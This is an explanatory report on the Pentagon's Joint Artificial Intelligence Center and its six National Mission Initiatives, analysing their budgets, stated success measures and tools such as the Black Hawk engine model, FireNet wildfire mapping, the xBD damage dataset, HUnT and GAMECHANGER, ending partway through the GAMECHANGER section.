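# The National Mission Initiatives of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

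## What the National Mission Initiatives were and what they cost

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) was the US Department of Defense's central office for artificial intelligence from June 2018 until 2022, when the department folded it into the office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO). Its purpose was to speed up the military's adoption of AI, mostly by fitting commercial technology into military systems. Its staff grouped their first projects into six lines of work called National Mission Initiatives (NMIs): predictive maintenance, disaster relief, cyber defense, health, office automation and joint warfighting. ("Joint" means involving more than one military service.) The JAIC's budgets totaled about $610 million from fiscal year (FY) 2019 through FY2021, which ran from October 2018 to September 2021.

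### Origins

The department already had one prominent AI project when it set up the JAIC. In April 2017, the deputy secretary of defense had created Project Maven, whose teams trained software to pick out objects in the huge volume of video that drones collect. The 2018 National Defense Strategy then ranked AI among the technologies that would transform warfare, and the department set up the JAIC that June. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2022 audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), the Senate confirmed the first director in December 2018. He was Jack Shanahan, an Air Force lieutenant general who had led Maven.

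The new office inherited Maven's approach as well as its leader. The JAIC's first budget request under its own heading is in the *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) of the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks and carried the JAIC's budget line. (RDT&E, or research, development, test and evaluation, is the part of the defense budget that pays for prototypes.) The request called Maven the "pathfinder" and said the JAIC would carry the same methods into other missions. It also said that the military had designed most of its data systems before modern AI, so engineers had to do specialized integration work before an algorithm could run inside them. The JAIC proposed to do that work on "existing programs of record", meaning systems that already had a budget and an office in charge of them.

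This left basic research to others. *DOD's New AI Center Ramps Up* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2019) reports that Jill Crisman, the JAIC's chief scientist, told a conference in May 2019 that her office did "AI now", while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, worked on "AI Next". The article also reports her admission that the JAIC was still setting up many of its own processes.

### How an initiative was meant to work

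A National Mission Initiative was a group of projects that the JAIC itself ran, on a problem that several parts of the military shared. A Component Mission Initiative (CMI) belonged to one service or agency, and the JAIC only helped. Maven, the JAIC's model project, was the standard example of a CMI, since the under secretary of defense for intelligence kept control of it. By 2021 the Defense Information Systems Agency had dropped the CMI label from its budget text, though it still described the same kind of help to individual components, and GAO's auditors wrote only of "mission initiatives".

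The JAIC described its intended cycle in pieces. It would first choose an urgent problem, operational or administrative, based on its military partners' requirements. It would then pick companies and universities to adapt existing AI to that problem. The JAIC would test the resulting prototype with a military user in realistic conditions, to estimate what several services might gain in performance or money by adopting the technology. If the prototype proved useful, the JAIC would hand it over to a service or agency. After this step, which the Pentagon calls "transition", the recipient pays to run and maintain the product. Predictive maintenance was to follow this path from a pilot on special operations helicopters to the fleets of the Army, Navy and Air Force.

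The last step was to make the work reusable. The JAIC wanted each project to leave behind standard ways of handling data, testing and cybersecurity, and it planned to put the software on the Joint Common Foundation, its shared cloud platform, where other teams could reuse it. Once an initiative had handed over its current work, its people and money would move to something new. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2021 Budget Estimates* (2020) describes a plan to start up to five new lines of effort this way in FY2021.

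The whole cycle depended on the handover, the step the JAIC controlled least. The JAIC could pay for a prototype, but it could not make the Army budget for one. This difficulty was familiar in the department. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a February report on weapon systems that shares its main title with the March audit, cites defense officials who said that AI, like other new technologies, often has trouble moving from development to its intended users.

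### The six lines, their names and their dates

All six lines have one set of names in the February 2020 budget book and another in later documents. The later names were in use by July 2020, when FedScoop's *The vast majority of JAIC's money is going toward warfighting* (2020) listed them.

| Line of work | Early name | Later name | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive maintenance | Predictive Maintenance | Joint Logistics | FY2019 |
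| Disaster relief | Humanitarian Assistance and Disaster Relief | Threat Reduction and Protection | FY2019 |
| Cyber defense | Cyber Sense-making | Joint Information Warfare | FY2020 in the budget books; announced by May 2019 |
| Health | Predictive Health, also Warfighter Health | Warfighter Health | FY2020 |
| Office automation | Intelligent Business Automation | Business Process Transformation | FY2020 or FY2021 in the same budget book; announced by May 2019 |
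| Joint warfighting | Joint Warfighting | Joint Warfighting Operations | FY2020 |

The dates for two of the lines conflict. Crisman presented cyber and office automation as new NMIs in May 2019 (FY2019), and a Pentagon spokeswoman said then that the cyber team was starting with a survey of commercial products. But the Defense Information Systems Agency gave FY2020 as the year the cyber initiative began. Its February 2020 book contradicts itself on office automation. Under the FY2020 plans, the JAIC would expand into the area that year, but under the FY2021 plans, it would begin the initiative a year later. The agency never defined whether an initiative began with its announcement, first contract or first experiment, which can easily fall in different years.

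Some of the new names also covered new work. By FY2022 the former cyber line included tools for messaging and influencing foreign audiences. A budget sentence about "Joint Information Warfare" may therefore have little to do with the project announced in 2019, which was about finding intruders on a network.

### Following the budget line

The JAIC's prototype money came through program element 0604532K, a numbered line in the defense budget. The line shows no funding for FY2019 because the JAIC was then under the department's chief information officer. It was created when the JAIC moved to the Defense Information Systems Agency.

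For FY2020, the agency requested $208.8 million. Congress cut $25.0 million as a "general reduction" not tied to any particular project, leaving $183.8 million. In the same request, the agency projected only $34.1 million a year for FY2021 through FY2024. It did not explain the drop. It may have planned to build a batch of prototypes quickly and then hand them all over, but this is a guess.

In February 2020, less than a year after its earlier projection, the agency asked for $132.1 million for FY2021, almost four times the projected amount. It planned to request between $128.0 million and $154.8 million for each year through FY2025. It said the extra money would speed up the delivery of algorithms and prepare them for adoption by the services. Congress added $5.0 million, bringing the FY2021 figure to $137.1 million.

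The FY2021 request was still $51.8 million below the FY2020 level. The agency attributed this decrease to the transfer of products from the disaster relief, maintenance and cyber initiatives. However, it wrote this in February 2020, and in the same pages it planned for the JAIC to begin handing over its maintenance and disaster relief work in FY2021, so the saving was a forecast and isn't evidence that the handovers succeeded.

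Then the line seems to collapse. In the Defense Information Systems Agency's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2022 Budget Estimates* (2021), the request under the old heading is $10.0 million, a fall of $127.0 million in one year. The agency broke the fall down like this:

- $106.4 million moved to a new budget activity for software, which the department was testing as a simpler way to fund digital projects.
- $11.6 million came from rephasing (shifting money between years) and technical adjustments.
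- $5.0 million was the end of a one-time "geo-analytics" effort, the same amount that Congress had added for FY2021.
- $4.0 million was attributed to two helicopter maintenance products that the JAIC had handed to Army aviation units.

So 84 percent of the fall came from reclassifying the money. Under the new software heading, the agency requested another $186.6 million for the JAIC, for a total of $196.7 million. That total was much larger than FY2021's only because $72.7 million of it had moved from operation and maintenance, the part of the budget that covers running costs. Without that transfer, the FY2022 request was $123.9 million, about a tenth less than the year before.

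The $4.0 million is the only price the agency put on finished handovers. In February 2020 it had requested $132.058 million for FY2021 and projected $128.049 million for FY2022. The difference, $4.009 million, is exactly the amount it attributed to the helicopter products fifteen months later. Planners may have foreseen the handover and priced it correctly, but it seems likelier that somebody needed a reason for a decrease already in the budget plan and cited the helicopter products. Either way, the sum is poor evidence of what the products cost or saved.

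The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2023 Budget Estimates* (2022) moves the JAIC's FY2022 funding from the software heading back to the old one, at $148.4 million, and no longer lists the JAIC among the agency's software pilots. It also lowers the FY2021 figure from $137.1 million to $128.2 million without explanation. The FY2023 line is zero because the JAIC's work had passed to the CDAO.

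### What the $610 million covers

GAO's March 2022 audit gave much larger totals for the JAIC's budget: $89 million in FY2019, $242.5 million in FY2020 and $278.2 million in FY2021. These totals cover the whole office, whereas program element 0604532K covered only RDT&E. The table compares the two, using the FY2021 amount that Congress originally provided.

| Fiscal year | Whole JAIC budget ($ million) | Program element 0604532K ($ million) | Difference ($ million) |
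|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 89.0 | 0.0 | 89.0 |
| 2020 | 242.5 | 183.8 | 58.7 |
| 2021 | 278.2 | 137.1 | 141.1 |
| Total | 609.7 | 320.9 | 288.8 |

Nearly half of the $610 million therefore falls outside the budget line that paid for prototypes. The FY2019 portion is the easiest to explain, because the JAIC was still under the chief information officer and the line did not yet exist. GAO did not itemize how that year's $89 million was spent.

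Running costs are the obvious possible explanation for the difference in the later years. The $72.7 million that the agency moved out of operation and maintenance for FY2022 was to pay for program managers, data specialists, testers and the cloud services behind the Joint Common Foundation. If the JAIC's running costs were about the same in FY2021, they would explain about half of that year's difference, leaving about $68 million unexplained. Neither GAO nor the agency published a breakdown that accounts for the rest. The $610 million is best read as the budget of an office, including salaries, contractors and computing, rather than the cost of six sets of AI projects.

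### No split by initiative

The budget exhibits, the forms that justify each request to Congress, do not show how much went to each of the six lines. The agency reported all of the program element's money as a single project with a single cost entry, "Product Development". It listed the contractor and location as "TBD" (to be determined), and was still doing so in May 2021 for the FY2020 money, although that fiscal year had ended the previous September. Only three small sums are tied to identifiable work: the $5.0 million for geo-analytics, the $4.0 million for the helicopter products, and $8.0 million in the FY2022 request for a platform to forecast the effects of COVID-19.

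When the department compiled its first inventory of AI projects in April 2021, it counted 685 but could not supply funding estimates for them. An official told GAO that AI is usually one piece of a larger program and that budget documents do not separate it out. That explanation is reasonable for a targeting pod or a ship, but it hardly applies to the JAIC, whose program element paid only for AI and the tools to build it.

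Nand Mulchandani, the JAIC's acting director, came closest to giving a breakdown of spending by initiative at a July 2020 press briefing. He said that joint warfighting was getting more money in FY2020 than the other five initiatives combined, though FedScoop noted that he gave no dollar figures. His statement means that joint warfighting got more than half of the spending on initiatives, which is a weaker claim than the "vast majority" in FedScoop's headline. That share can't be converted into dollars because the $183.8 million budget line also paid for building the shared cloud platform, and Mulchandani did not say how much was left for the initiatives.

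In spring 2020 the JAIC's warfighting initiative gained a five-year task order with the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, worth up to $800 million. C4ISRNET's *Pentagon AI center shifts focus to joint warfighting operations* (2020) reported that Mulchandani acknowledged this was more than the JAIC's entire budget for the next few years and that the office would not spend all of it. Because the $800 million was a ceiling on orders, it is almost no guide to what the initiative cost.

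### The stated measures of success

With its FY2020 request the Defense Information Systems Agency named five measures by which to judge the JAIC:

- **Time:** military personnel can carry out a process faster than they could before.
- **Money:** they can avoid duplicated effort and work at lower cost, for example in repairs and supply.
- **Realism:** they can create an environment closer to the real world than current tools allow.
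- **Fidelity:** the department and its partners work together, and AI arrives sooner than earlier projections.
- **Transition:** the JAIC selects the projects most likely to reach operational use.

They had no numerical targets, baselines or deadlines. Time and money would have been easy enough to quantify, for example as hours of maintenance avoided per aircraft. Realism seems to have been meant for a training simulator, and it is hard to see how it would apply to an engine model or an office form. The wording on transition is the most consequential weakness, because it concerns the choice of projects, so the JAIC could have met it without completing a handover.

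The agency left the measures out of the JAIC's exhibits for FY2021 and FY2022. The FY2021 plans contain a few numbers, such as a goal of doing 90 percent of the initiatives' development and testing on the Joint Common Foundation, but that would show where the engineers worked, not whether the initiatives helped service members. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, had found in 2019 that the department as a whole had no metrics for progress toward its AI goals. GAO's auditors examined nine of the department's AI strategies and plans and found a full set of activities, milestones and performance measures in only one. They recommended guidance that would define outcomes and include key performance indicators for AI. The department agreed in early 2022, when it was already setting up the JAIC's successor.

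## Predictive maintenance and disaster relief

The JAIC started work on predictive maintenance and disaster relief in early 2019, so these two initiatives had the most time to produce something a mechanic or firefighter could use. Both delivered tools to people outside the JAIC, but it is much harder to establish how well the tools worked.

### Why the maintenance team chose the Black Hawk

Most military maintenance is either corrective, where mechanics fix what has broken, or preventive, where they replace parts after a set number of days or flight hours. Predictive maintenance uses data from the individual machine to estimate when a part will fail, so that mechanics can replace it shortly before then. According to *Mission Ready*, an article on the JAIC's website, the Defense Department spent $78 billion a year on maintenance and another $150 billion on logistics.

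The JAIC started with the H-60 Black Hawk helicopter because several services fly versions of it. A model that worked on the Army's engines might also work on the Navy's and the Air Force's. An Army official gave the same reason in the DoD Inspector General's June 2022 audit of predictive maintenance.

The Army, Navy and Air Force all fly the H-60, but their data on it may not match. *Data Ontology Changes Maintenance Paradigm on a Global Scale*, from the manufacturing research consortium NCMS, describes how the services, and even individual workshops, may use different terms for the same part. In May 2020 the JAIC was still asking companies, universities and other agencies to help it assemble a full history of every H-60 in the three services. It also wanted an automatic feed of current data, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Wants Better Data For Its Predictive Aircraft Maintenance AI* (2020).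 The main advantage of choosing the H-60 was therefore still mostly theoretical more than a year into the initiative.

### The engine health model

Carnegie Mellon University's Auton Lab worked with the JAIC to build the first tool, which was for the Army's 160th Special Operations Aviation Regiment. According to the university's *Machine Learning Identifies Precursors of Engine Failure* (2021), the researchers' algorithms searched flight and maintenance data, including engine pressures, temperatures and speeds, for combinations of readings that could give early warning of trouble.

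The JAIC says the model gives the probability of a "hot start", in which an engine overheats as it starts up and then needs maintenance. Carnegie Mellon describes a broader warning that an engine could fail within a few flight hours, with overheating at startup as one of the signs. The hot start prediction would be easier to check, because a crew can record whether one happened, whereas if mechanics pull a suspect engine, nobody learns whether it would have failed.

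The regiment used the output to plan maintenance and to keep doubtful engines off critical or remote missions. Artur Dubrawski, the lab's director, explained that crews who shut down their engines during a mission need to be certain the engines will restart.

The researchers' main difficulty was that the regiment maintained its helicopters well, so the data contained few examples of impending failure. To compensate, they built some of the physics of the engine into their models. Because failures are rare, a simple accuracy figure is also nearly useless. If one flight in a thousand preceded a failure, a model that never gave a warning would be right 99.9 percent of the time. The useful figures would be the share of real failures that the model predicted and the share of its warnings that were false, but neither Carnegie Mellon's article nor the JAIC's includes them. Carnegie Mellon cites a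 potential saving of more than $100 million a year, but that estimate is for the lab's earlier work on Air Force F-16s.

There is better evidence of a handover. Dana Deasy, the department's chief information officer, announced that the JAIC had delivered its first product, a Black Hawk maintenance tool, to Special Operations Command, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon’s New AI Center Has Delivered Maintenance Tool For Black Hawks*. In mid-2020 the JAIC listed the model's transfer to the regiment among its recent milestones. In May 2021 the Defense Information Systems Agency named a second recipient, the Army's aviation center at Fort Rucker, Alabama.

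The agency counted two products in this handover but named only the engine model. It may have left the other product unnamed, or counted the engine model twice because it went to two places. The JAIC's project with Carnegie Mellon ended in September 2020, and the lab continued its maintenance research with the Army's AI Task Force. It is unclear whether the regiment still uses the model.

### Correcting the maintenance records

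Another tool, the JAIC's Work Unit Code Corrector, used mechanics' written notes to correct the part and labor codes in maintenance records. Military mechanics document each job with a set of codes. *MIL-DTL-38769E*, the specification for the manuals that list them, covers codes for the component (the "work unit"), the type of maintenance, the action taken, when the fault was discovered and how the part malfunctioned. Mechanics also write a short note, often in jargon and local abbreviations. If a mechanic picks the wrong code, the note may be the only record of the right information.

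Here is an invented record, to illustrate the task. A mechanic writes "R/R #2 eng ign exciter, ops ck good", but enters the component code for the engine's starter and the action code for an inspection. A corrector would have to do the following:

1. Expand the shorthand: the mechanic removed and replaced the ignition exciter on the number 2 engine, and the engine then passed an operational check. (The exciter powers the spark that lights the fuel.)
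2. Find the codes for "ignition exciter" and for "removed and replaced".
3. Compare them with the codes that the mechanic entered, and see that both differ.
4. Change the record from an inspected starter to a replaced exciter.

Without the correction, a model trained on the record would miss a replaced exciter and count an inspection that never took place. But the corrector can also overwrite a code that was right, so its value depends on how often it fixes errors and how often it introduces them. Neither the JAIC's account of its maintenance milestones nor its FY2022 budget plans mention the tool, so its delivery is harder to confirm than the engine model's. Its error rate is unknown.

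### Engine teardowns and missing flight data

A third tool, AutoFire, was for engines that had already failed. Mechanics send some of these to Corpus Christi Army Depot in Texas, where workers take them apart and inspect the components. Experts then study the findings to determine why the engine failed. An engine that produced too little torque, for example, might have sucked in a foreign object. AutoFire was meant to analyze the teardown data and identify the primary cause of failure, which would save time for a board of experts that met every quarter.

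The JAIC paid for AutoFire, and another Pentagon AI office developed it. By mid-2020 the JAIC had found a recipient, the Army's Aviation and Missile Command. James Snyder, a branch chief at the command, predicted that AutoFire "will reduce the need for the manual board process", but he gave no figure for hours saved (Parrish, 2021, *AMCOM G-3 partners with JAIC*, an Army article dated February 11, 2021).

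The JAIC sponsored a tool called VSTAR for the HH-60G Pave Hawk, the Air Force's version of the helicopter. A sensor at the base of the main rotor measures the loads on the aircraft in flight. Engineers use these measurements to decide when a helicopter needs maintenance and when it has reached the end of its life. The readings are unusable on as many as 10 percent of flights. Maintainers then have to assume that the aircraft was under the worst possible stress for the entire flight, which overstates its wear.

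According to Georgia Tech's *Virtual Sensing in Predictive Maintenance Helps Boost Rotorcraft Availability*, published in December 2021, the university's researchers trained a neural network on four terabytes of old flight data. The network estimates the missing readings from the helicopter's other sensors, with help from simulations of airflow. The researchers reconstructed data covering 6,500 flight hours, and the Air Force adopted VSTAR for its routine structural analysis after flights. (Georgia Tech also cites more than 270 days of improved measurements, but this is the same 6,500 hours divided by 24.)

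VSTAR is the best-documented success of the maintenance projects, because a military service made it part of a regular process and there is a count of the data it repaired. David Alvord, who led the research, said it had increased the Air Force's aircraft availability, but Georgia Tech did not report how many more helicopters were available or for how long. It described the cost savings as potential.

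### What auditors and users said about maintenance

The inspector general's audit found that, as of June 2022, the department had not fully implemented predictive maintenance on any weapon system. The auditors meant that no service regularly replaced parts based on forecasts outside a test or pilot. Army officials told the auditors about the JAIC's work on the Black Hawk, but described it as collecting data and developing algorithms.

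Officials also told the auditors that they had no standard way to distinguish parts that mechanics removed because of a forecast from parts they removed for other reasons. This may be why the JAIC's tools have so few documented results, since nobody can work out how many forecast-based removals were justified without a record of which ones they were. The Air Force did track such removals, using a separate toolkit it had obtained through the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. The toolkit covered 16 types of equipment by January 2022.

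GAO's *Military Readiness* reached a similar conclusion in December 2022. The Army had equipped all of its Black Hawks with predictive maintenance technology, but did not regularly use it on any aircraft to replace parts or postpone scheduled work. Some Army officials still considered predictive maintenance somewhat experimental. The engine model may still have been useful in one regiment, but these findings show that the JAIC's plan to spread such tools from special operations helicopters to whole fleets had not succeeded by the time the JAIC closed.

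Major General Thomas O'Connor, commander of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command, was more positive. "Every day we are getting these red flags," he said in Military Times' *US Army turns to predictive maintenance to cut mishaps* (2023). He said mechanics were replacing components earlier to prevent catastrophic failures, and one of the article's examples was a Black Hawk with abnormal tail rotor vibrations. But the article doesn't connect these warnings to a JAIC tool, and the Army had been fitting sensors to its helicopters since 2005, so the JAIC may have had no part in the warnings.

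### Mapping wildfires from drone video

The disaster relief team first set out to give firefighters more current maps. In September 2019 the JAIC (2019) explained that crews often received new maps only once or twice a day, and that each could be eight or more hours old on arrival. Nextgov's *Pentagon’s New AI Center is Developing Tech that Could Revolutionize Disaster Response* (2019) describes the team's plan to film fires from the air and use software to find the flames. The JAIC promised updates in "near-real time", a phrase without a fixed meaning, and Wildfire Today reported the goal of sending out maps about once an hour through an app.

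The JAIC had hired CrowdAI, an image analysis company, in 2018 to build the software, which was called FireNet. The company's presentation CrowdAI's *Automated Wildfire Mapping* (2022) sets out the steps:

1. An MQ-9 drone of the California Air National Guard films the fire with visible-light and infrared cameras.
2. The drone transmits the video to an air operations center at March Air Reserve Base in California.
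3. Software matches each frame of the video to a latitude and longitude.
4. A neural network marks the burning areas in the frame.
5. Software joins the marks from many frames into a single map of the fire line.
6. The Guard's 163rd Attack Wing displays the map on its shared operations screen and sends it to firefighters at CAL FIRE, the state's fire agency.

The third step matters as much as the fourth, because a well-drawn fire line in the wrong place could send a crew into danger. The speed of the whole process also depends on how quickly the drone can cover the edge of a large fire, which better image recognition can't change.

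The JAIC planned to begin field tests with the California National Guard in the fall of 2019, and to offer the system to Guard units in other states if the tests went well. Before the tests, Lieutenant Colonel Thomas Keegan, the Guard's public affairs director, said the technology would help contain fires "smarter and faster". The main evidence of later use is CrowdAI's presentation, in which the company said the Guard and CAL FIRE used FireNet continuously through the 2021 fire season.

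If that is right, FireNet went from a demonstration to a working tool in real emergencies. The claim is plausible because CrowdAI named the unit and agency involved, but it comes from the vendor's marketing material. CrowdAI didn't report how old the new maps were when firefighters received them or how far the marked fire lines were from the real ones. The JAIC had published how long the delay was before FireNet, so a single measurement afterward would have shown the improvement.

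### Grading building damage: xView2 and xBD

The other main use of images was to assess buildings after a disaster, which otherwise requires people on the ground within a day or two. The xView2 challenge offered prizes for software that could find buildings in a satellite image taken before a disaster and grade the damage to them in one taken afterward. Its dataset came from *xBD* (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2019).

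The JAIC played a small part in this work. The dataset's creators worked at Carnegie Mellon, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Department of Defense and CrowdAI. They thanked one JAIC officer, Colonel Christopher Dinote, for expert help with the dataset and the challenge, in a long list that also included staff from state and federal disaster agencies. The JAIC may have planned to use the results, but calling xBD a JAIC product would overstate its role.

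The dataset covers 19 disasters, with 22,068 images of about 45,000 square kilometers. Its reported total is 850,736 building annotations. The counts for the damage classes add up to exactly half of that, 425,368, so each building is evidently counted twice, once before the disaster and once after. Annotators outlined the buildings on the pre-disaster image, laid the outlines over the later image and graded the damage to each building on a four-level scale. Disaster experts checked random samples, found that 2 to 3 percent of the grades were wrong, and corrected them.

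The table gives the scale, the number of buildings at each level, and the F1 score of the simple model that Gupta and colleagues gave competitors as a starting point. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. Another 14,011 buildings had no classification.

| Level | Typical signs | Buildings | Starting model's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
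| No damage | No sign of water, burns or structural damage | 313,033 | 0.663 |
| Minor damage | Partly burnt, surrounded by water, cracked, or missing pieces of roof | 36,860 | 0.144 |
| Major damage | Partial collapse of a wall or roof, or surrounded by water or mud | 29,904 | 0.009 |
| Destroyed | Scorched, collapsed, covered by water or mud, or gone | 31,560 | 0.466 |

The model correctly identified fewer than one in 200 of the buildings with major damage, and often labeled them as having minor damage. Gupta and colleagues blamed the way they had trained it on such uneven classes, and expected other models to confuse minor and major damage too. They also warned against judging models by plain accuracy, because a program that labeled every building undamaged would be right about 75 percent of the time.

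Part of the confusion comes from the scale itself. It treats water around a building as a sign of minor damage and being surrounded by water or mud as a sign of major damage, so a house standing in floodwater could reasonably get either grade. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) points out that the surroundings are therefore part of the label in floods. A model can score well by recognizing water near a house, without detecting any damage to the house itself. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes a test for this kind of shortcut, in which other researchers blended single damaged buildings from xBD's tsunami images into undamaged scenes.

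A second limitation is that the standard test images come from disasters that also appear in the training data, according to *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset* (2024). A good score shows that a model can grade more buildings from a storm it has already seen, but emergency managers need to know how it will perform on the next storm, in a place with different buildings. Researchers still used xBD as a main benchmark in October 2026, which makes it the most durable work connected with the disaster relief line, but this is not evidence that responders have used it in a disaster.

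### The later disaster work

CrowdAI claimed in a presentation that Congress removed disaster response from the JAIC in 2020. But under the Defense Information Systems Agency's May 2021 plans, the JAIC would continue developing tools in FY2022 for damage assessment, drone video, search and rescue, and finding obstructed roads, under the line's new name. Congress may have moved some of the work, but the JAIC evidently still expected to do the rest. The plans also suggest that the handover of the disaster tools, which the agency had expected to begin in FY2021, was incomplete at best.

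The JAIC also had a COVID-19 supply project called Salus. The FY2022 budget request included $8.0 million for a platform to forecast the effects of the pandemic, which may have been related to Salus. A budget request can't show whether anyone moved supplies because of a forecast, which would be the test of such a project.

California's 163rd Attack Wing later took part in Project Theia, another National Guard effort to speed up disaster mapping. Theia's software matches drone video to geographic features and labels roads and landmarks, according to the U.S. Army's *National Guard employs AI to battle wildfires, improve disaster response*. It is unclear from the article whether Theia replaced FireNet or ran alongside it. Theia was intended to get information to people on the ground faster, so the wing evidently still considered the delay a problem.

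## Cyber defense, health, office automation and joint warfighting

Most products of the other four initiatives were still in development when the JAIC's last detailed plans came out in May 2021. The main exception was GAMECHANGER, a search engine for defense policy documents that gained thousands of users.

### Finding intruders on the network

In 2019 the military's cyber teams struggled to detect skilled intruders already inside the department's network. The teams relied mostly on fixed signatures and rules, according to the Defense Information Systems Agency's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019). A signature is a known pattern, such as the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, and a rule is a condition, such as "send an alert after ten failed logins". Both work only against attacks that somebody has already seen or imagined. An intruder who alters the file changes its fingerprint,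 and one who logs in with a stolen password may not break any rule. The teams also had to piece together clues by hand from many separate tools.

The JAIC wanted to use anomaly detection, which looks for departures from normal behavior. The agency did not specify the algorithms, but a system for finding misused accounts would typically work like this:

1. It gathers records of logins, connections and file transfers.
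2. It learns from them what is normal for each account or type of user.
3. It scores new activity by how far it departs from normal.
4. It sends the most unusual activity to an analyst.

A supply clerk's account that normally opens a few dozen records a day would get a high anomaly score if it copied thousands of files at 3 a.m., even if the password was correct. The JAIC also planned to automate the detection of malware and other suspicious events so that analysts could spend less time on repetitive checks. It wanted better maps of the network as well, since an analyst needs to know what a machine is for before judging whether its traffic is odd.

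The usual weakness of this approach is false alarms. If intruders controlled ten of a network's million accounts, a detector that caught nine of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the other accounts would give analysts nine real alerts and about 10,000 false ones.

Booz Allen announced in October 2019 that it would work on event detection, user monitoring and data engineering for the initiative (Booz Allen, 2019). The JAIC also planned to test competing tools on a "gold standard" benchmark dataset and put the best performers on the Joint Common Foundation for others to adopt, according to the Defense Information Systems Agency's *Department of Defense Fiscal Year (FY) 2021 Budget Estimates* (2020). A shared dataset is fairer than letting each developer choose its own test, but it contains only attacks that somebody has already identified, and traffic that is normal on one network may be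 strange on another. The agency gave no details of the dataset's contents and no scores for any tool.

By July 2020 the cyber work was part of the broader joint information warfare initiative. According to MeriTalk's *JAIC Missions Expand to Cyber, InfoOps, Acting Director Says*, Mulchandani, the JAIC's acting director, said that information security, like cybersecurity, had offensive and defensive modes. He also called language processing and speech-to-text fairly mature technology. The JAIC had set out to use mature commercial technology, which may help explain the change of direction.

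Besides the tools for influencing foreign audiences, the Defense Information Systems Agency's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2021) lists six products in the initiative's FY2022 plans but barely describes them. One of them, Medifor, shares its name with a DARPA program for detecting doctored images and video. The agency did not name a recipient for any of the six, and no public results show that the initiative's software caught an intruder that older tools had missed.

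### Disability decisions and medical images

When service members are seriously ill or injured, the military must decide whether they can continue to serve and, if not, what disability benefits they should receive. Reviewers may have to search long medical records for relevant evidence. The health team wanted to cut the time for these decisions from hours to minutes per person.

In FY2020 the team was to combine health records, physical performance data and Department of Veterans Affairs assessments in one repository. It would then build software to classify disabling conditions. The goal for FY2021 was to train a model to recognize all 50 conditions that the Defense Information Systems Agency called "categorically disabling". Wide use was to follow in later years. The agency did not list the conditions or say whether the model would make a recommendation or only point reviewers to the right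 pages.

Gilbert, in *DoD Joint AI Center (JAIC) Mission Initiative in the Spotlight*, quotes an April 2020 JAIC post that described the aim as shorter waits for service members. That is a different goal from saving reading time. A disability case can take months, with medical examinations and several stages of review, so saving a few hours of reading might hardly change the wait. The model's errors also differ in their consequences, since a service member could lose benefits if the model misses a condition, while a false match could help end a career.

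In February 2020, only months into the initiative's first year, the agency referred to "early successes" in classifying conditions but gave no figures. The disability model does not appear in its FY2022 plans, so the wide deployment it had anticipated probably did not happen on schedule.

The health team, led by Navy surgeon Captain Hassan Tetteh, was also working on an augmented-reality microscope for pathologists, who examine tissue for signs of disease. In such a microscope, a camera captures the view of the slide, a model marks suspicious tissue, and a display overlays the markings on what the pathologist sees. Pathologists can keep using ordinary glass slides. The JAIC's description included no trial results. The most useful trial would compare pathologists' accuracy and speed with and without the markings.

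For FY2022 the Defense Information Systems Agency planned to begin moving "Medical Imagery Analysis" into military diagnostic facilities, with help from the Defense Health Agency. This may have been the microscope under a more general name. The JAIC would also continue work on suicide prevention and on decision support for treating casualties where they are wounded. The agency gave little more than the projects' names. It is unclear, for example, whether the suicide prevention software was meant to identify people at risk or to help clinicians choose treatments. No results are public.

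### Automating office work

The business initiative began with robotic process automation, software that follows a script to carry out routine computer tasks, such as copying a number from a form into another system. Crisman, the JAIC's chief scientist, acknowledged in May 2019 that this wasn't entirely AI, C4ISRNET reported. The JAIC also needed permission to run scripts written by ordinary users on the department's systems.

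The Army was already using such automation in its finance offices. According to the JAIC, the Army eliminated nearly 30,000 hours of labor this way in FY2019 and expected to free up more than 100,000 in FY2020. These savings predate the JAIC's own finance product, HUnT (Humanless Unmatched Transactions), so they are not evidence that HUnT worked.

HUnT was for accounting problems that a fixed script could not solve. Suppose an agency pays two invoices with one transfer, and a clerk mistypes one of the order numbers. The payment then doesn't match any order in the accounting system, and somebody has to work out why. The Army estimated that such transactions were less than 2 percent of the department's total, but they amounted to billions of dollars. Each could take from a day to several months to resolve, and the backlog was about a year.

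HUnT's models would first label each transaction as simple or complex. They would then learn to sort the transactions by difficulty and importance, send some back to the ordinary automation with instructions for fixing them, and leave the hardest for people, despite the word "humanless" in the product's name.

More than 50 companies submitted proposals, and two, Vertosoft and Summit2Sea, won contracts within four months. One would work with the Army's main accounting system and the other with a system used by 24 defense agencies. The Defense Innovation Unit described this as a competition, but the companies would work with different data, so a higher success rate might only reflect easier transactions.

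The JAIC expected to continue developing HUnT in FY2022 and to begin handing it over. HUnT has no published match rate, error rate or total of hours saved. The error rate would be especially important, because a wrong match made with high confidence could hide a mistake from auditors.

### GAMECHANGER

GAMECHANGER is by far the best-documented product of the four later lines. According to the Brookings case study *GAMECHANGER*, the product began with Jacqueline Tame, a defense employee. She had seen counterterrorism planners struggle to find out which policies applied to their missions, while lawyers far away lacked the facts to advise them quickly. In late 2018 she proposed a decision aid to Shanahan, the JAIC's director. A user would enter the details of a mission, and the software would show which actions the rules allowed.

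A small government team wrote code that found connections between policy documents, but the department's security rules kept the team from moving it onto a shared network or using common open-source tools. The JAIC therefore added the project to Booz Allen's existing contract for Advana, the department's data platform. A combined team of 25 to 30 people started work in March 2020 and released the tool, called GAMECHANGER, that May.

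By then the team had a more modest goal. Tame had moved to a more senior position at the JAIC in 2019 and was no longer closely involved, and the others chose to build "a DOD policy Google". One program scans the documents and another builds an index of their contents, which GAMECHANGER uses to rank search results. It can also draw a graph of the documents that a policy cites. It can't determine whether two policies conflict or whether an action is legal, which was its original purpose.

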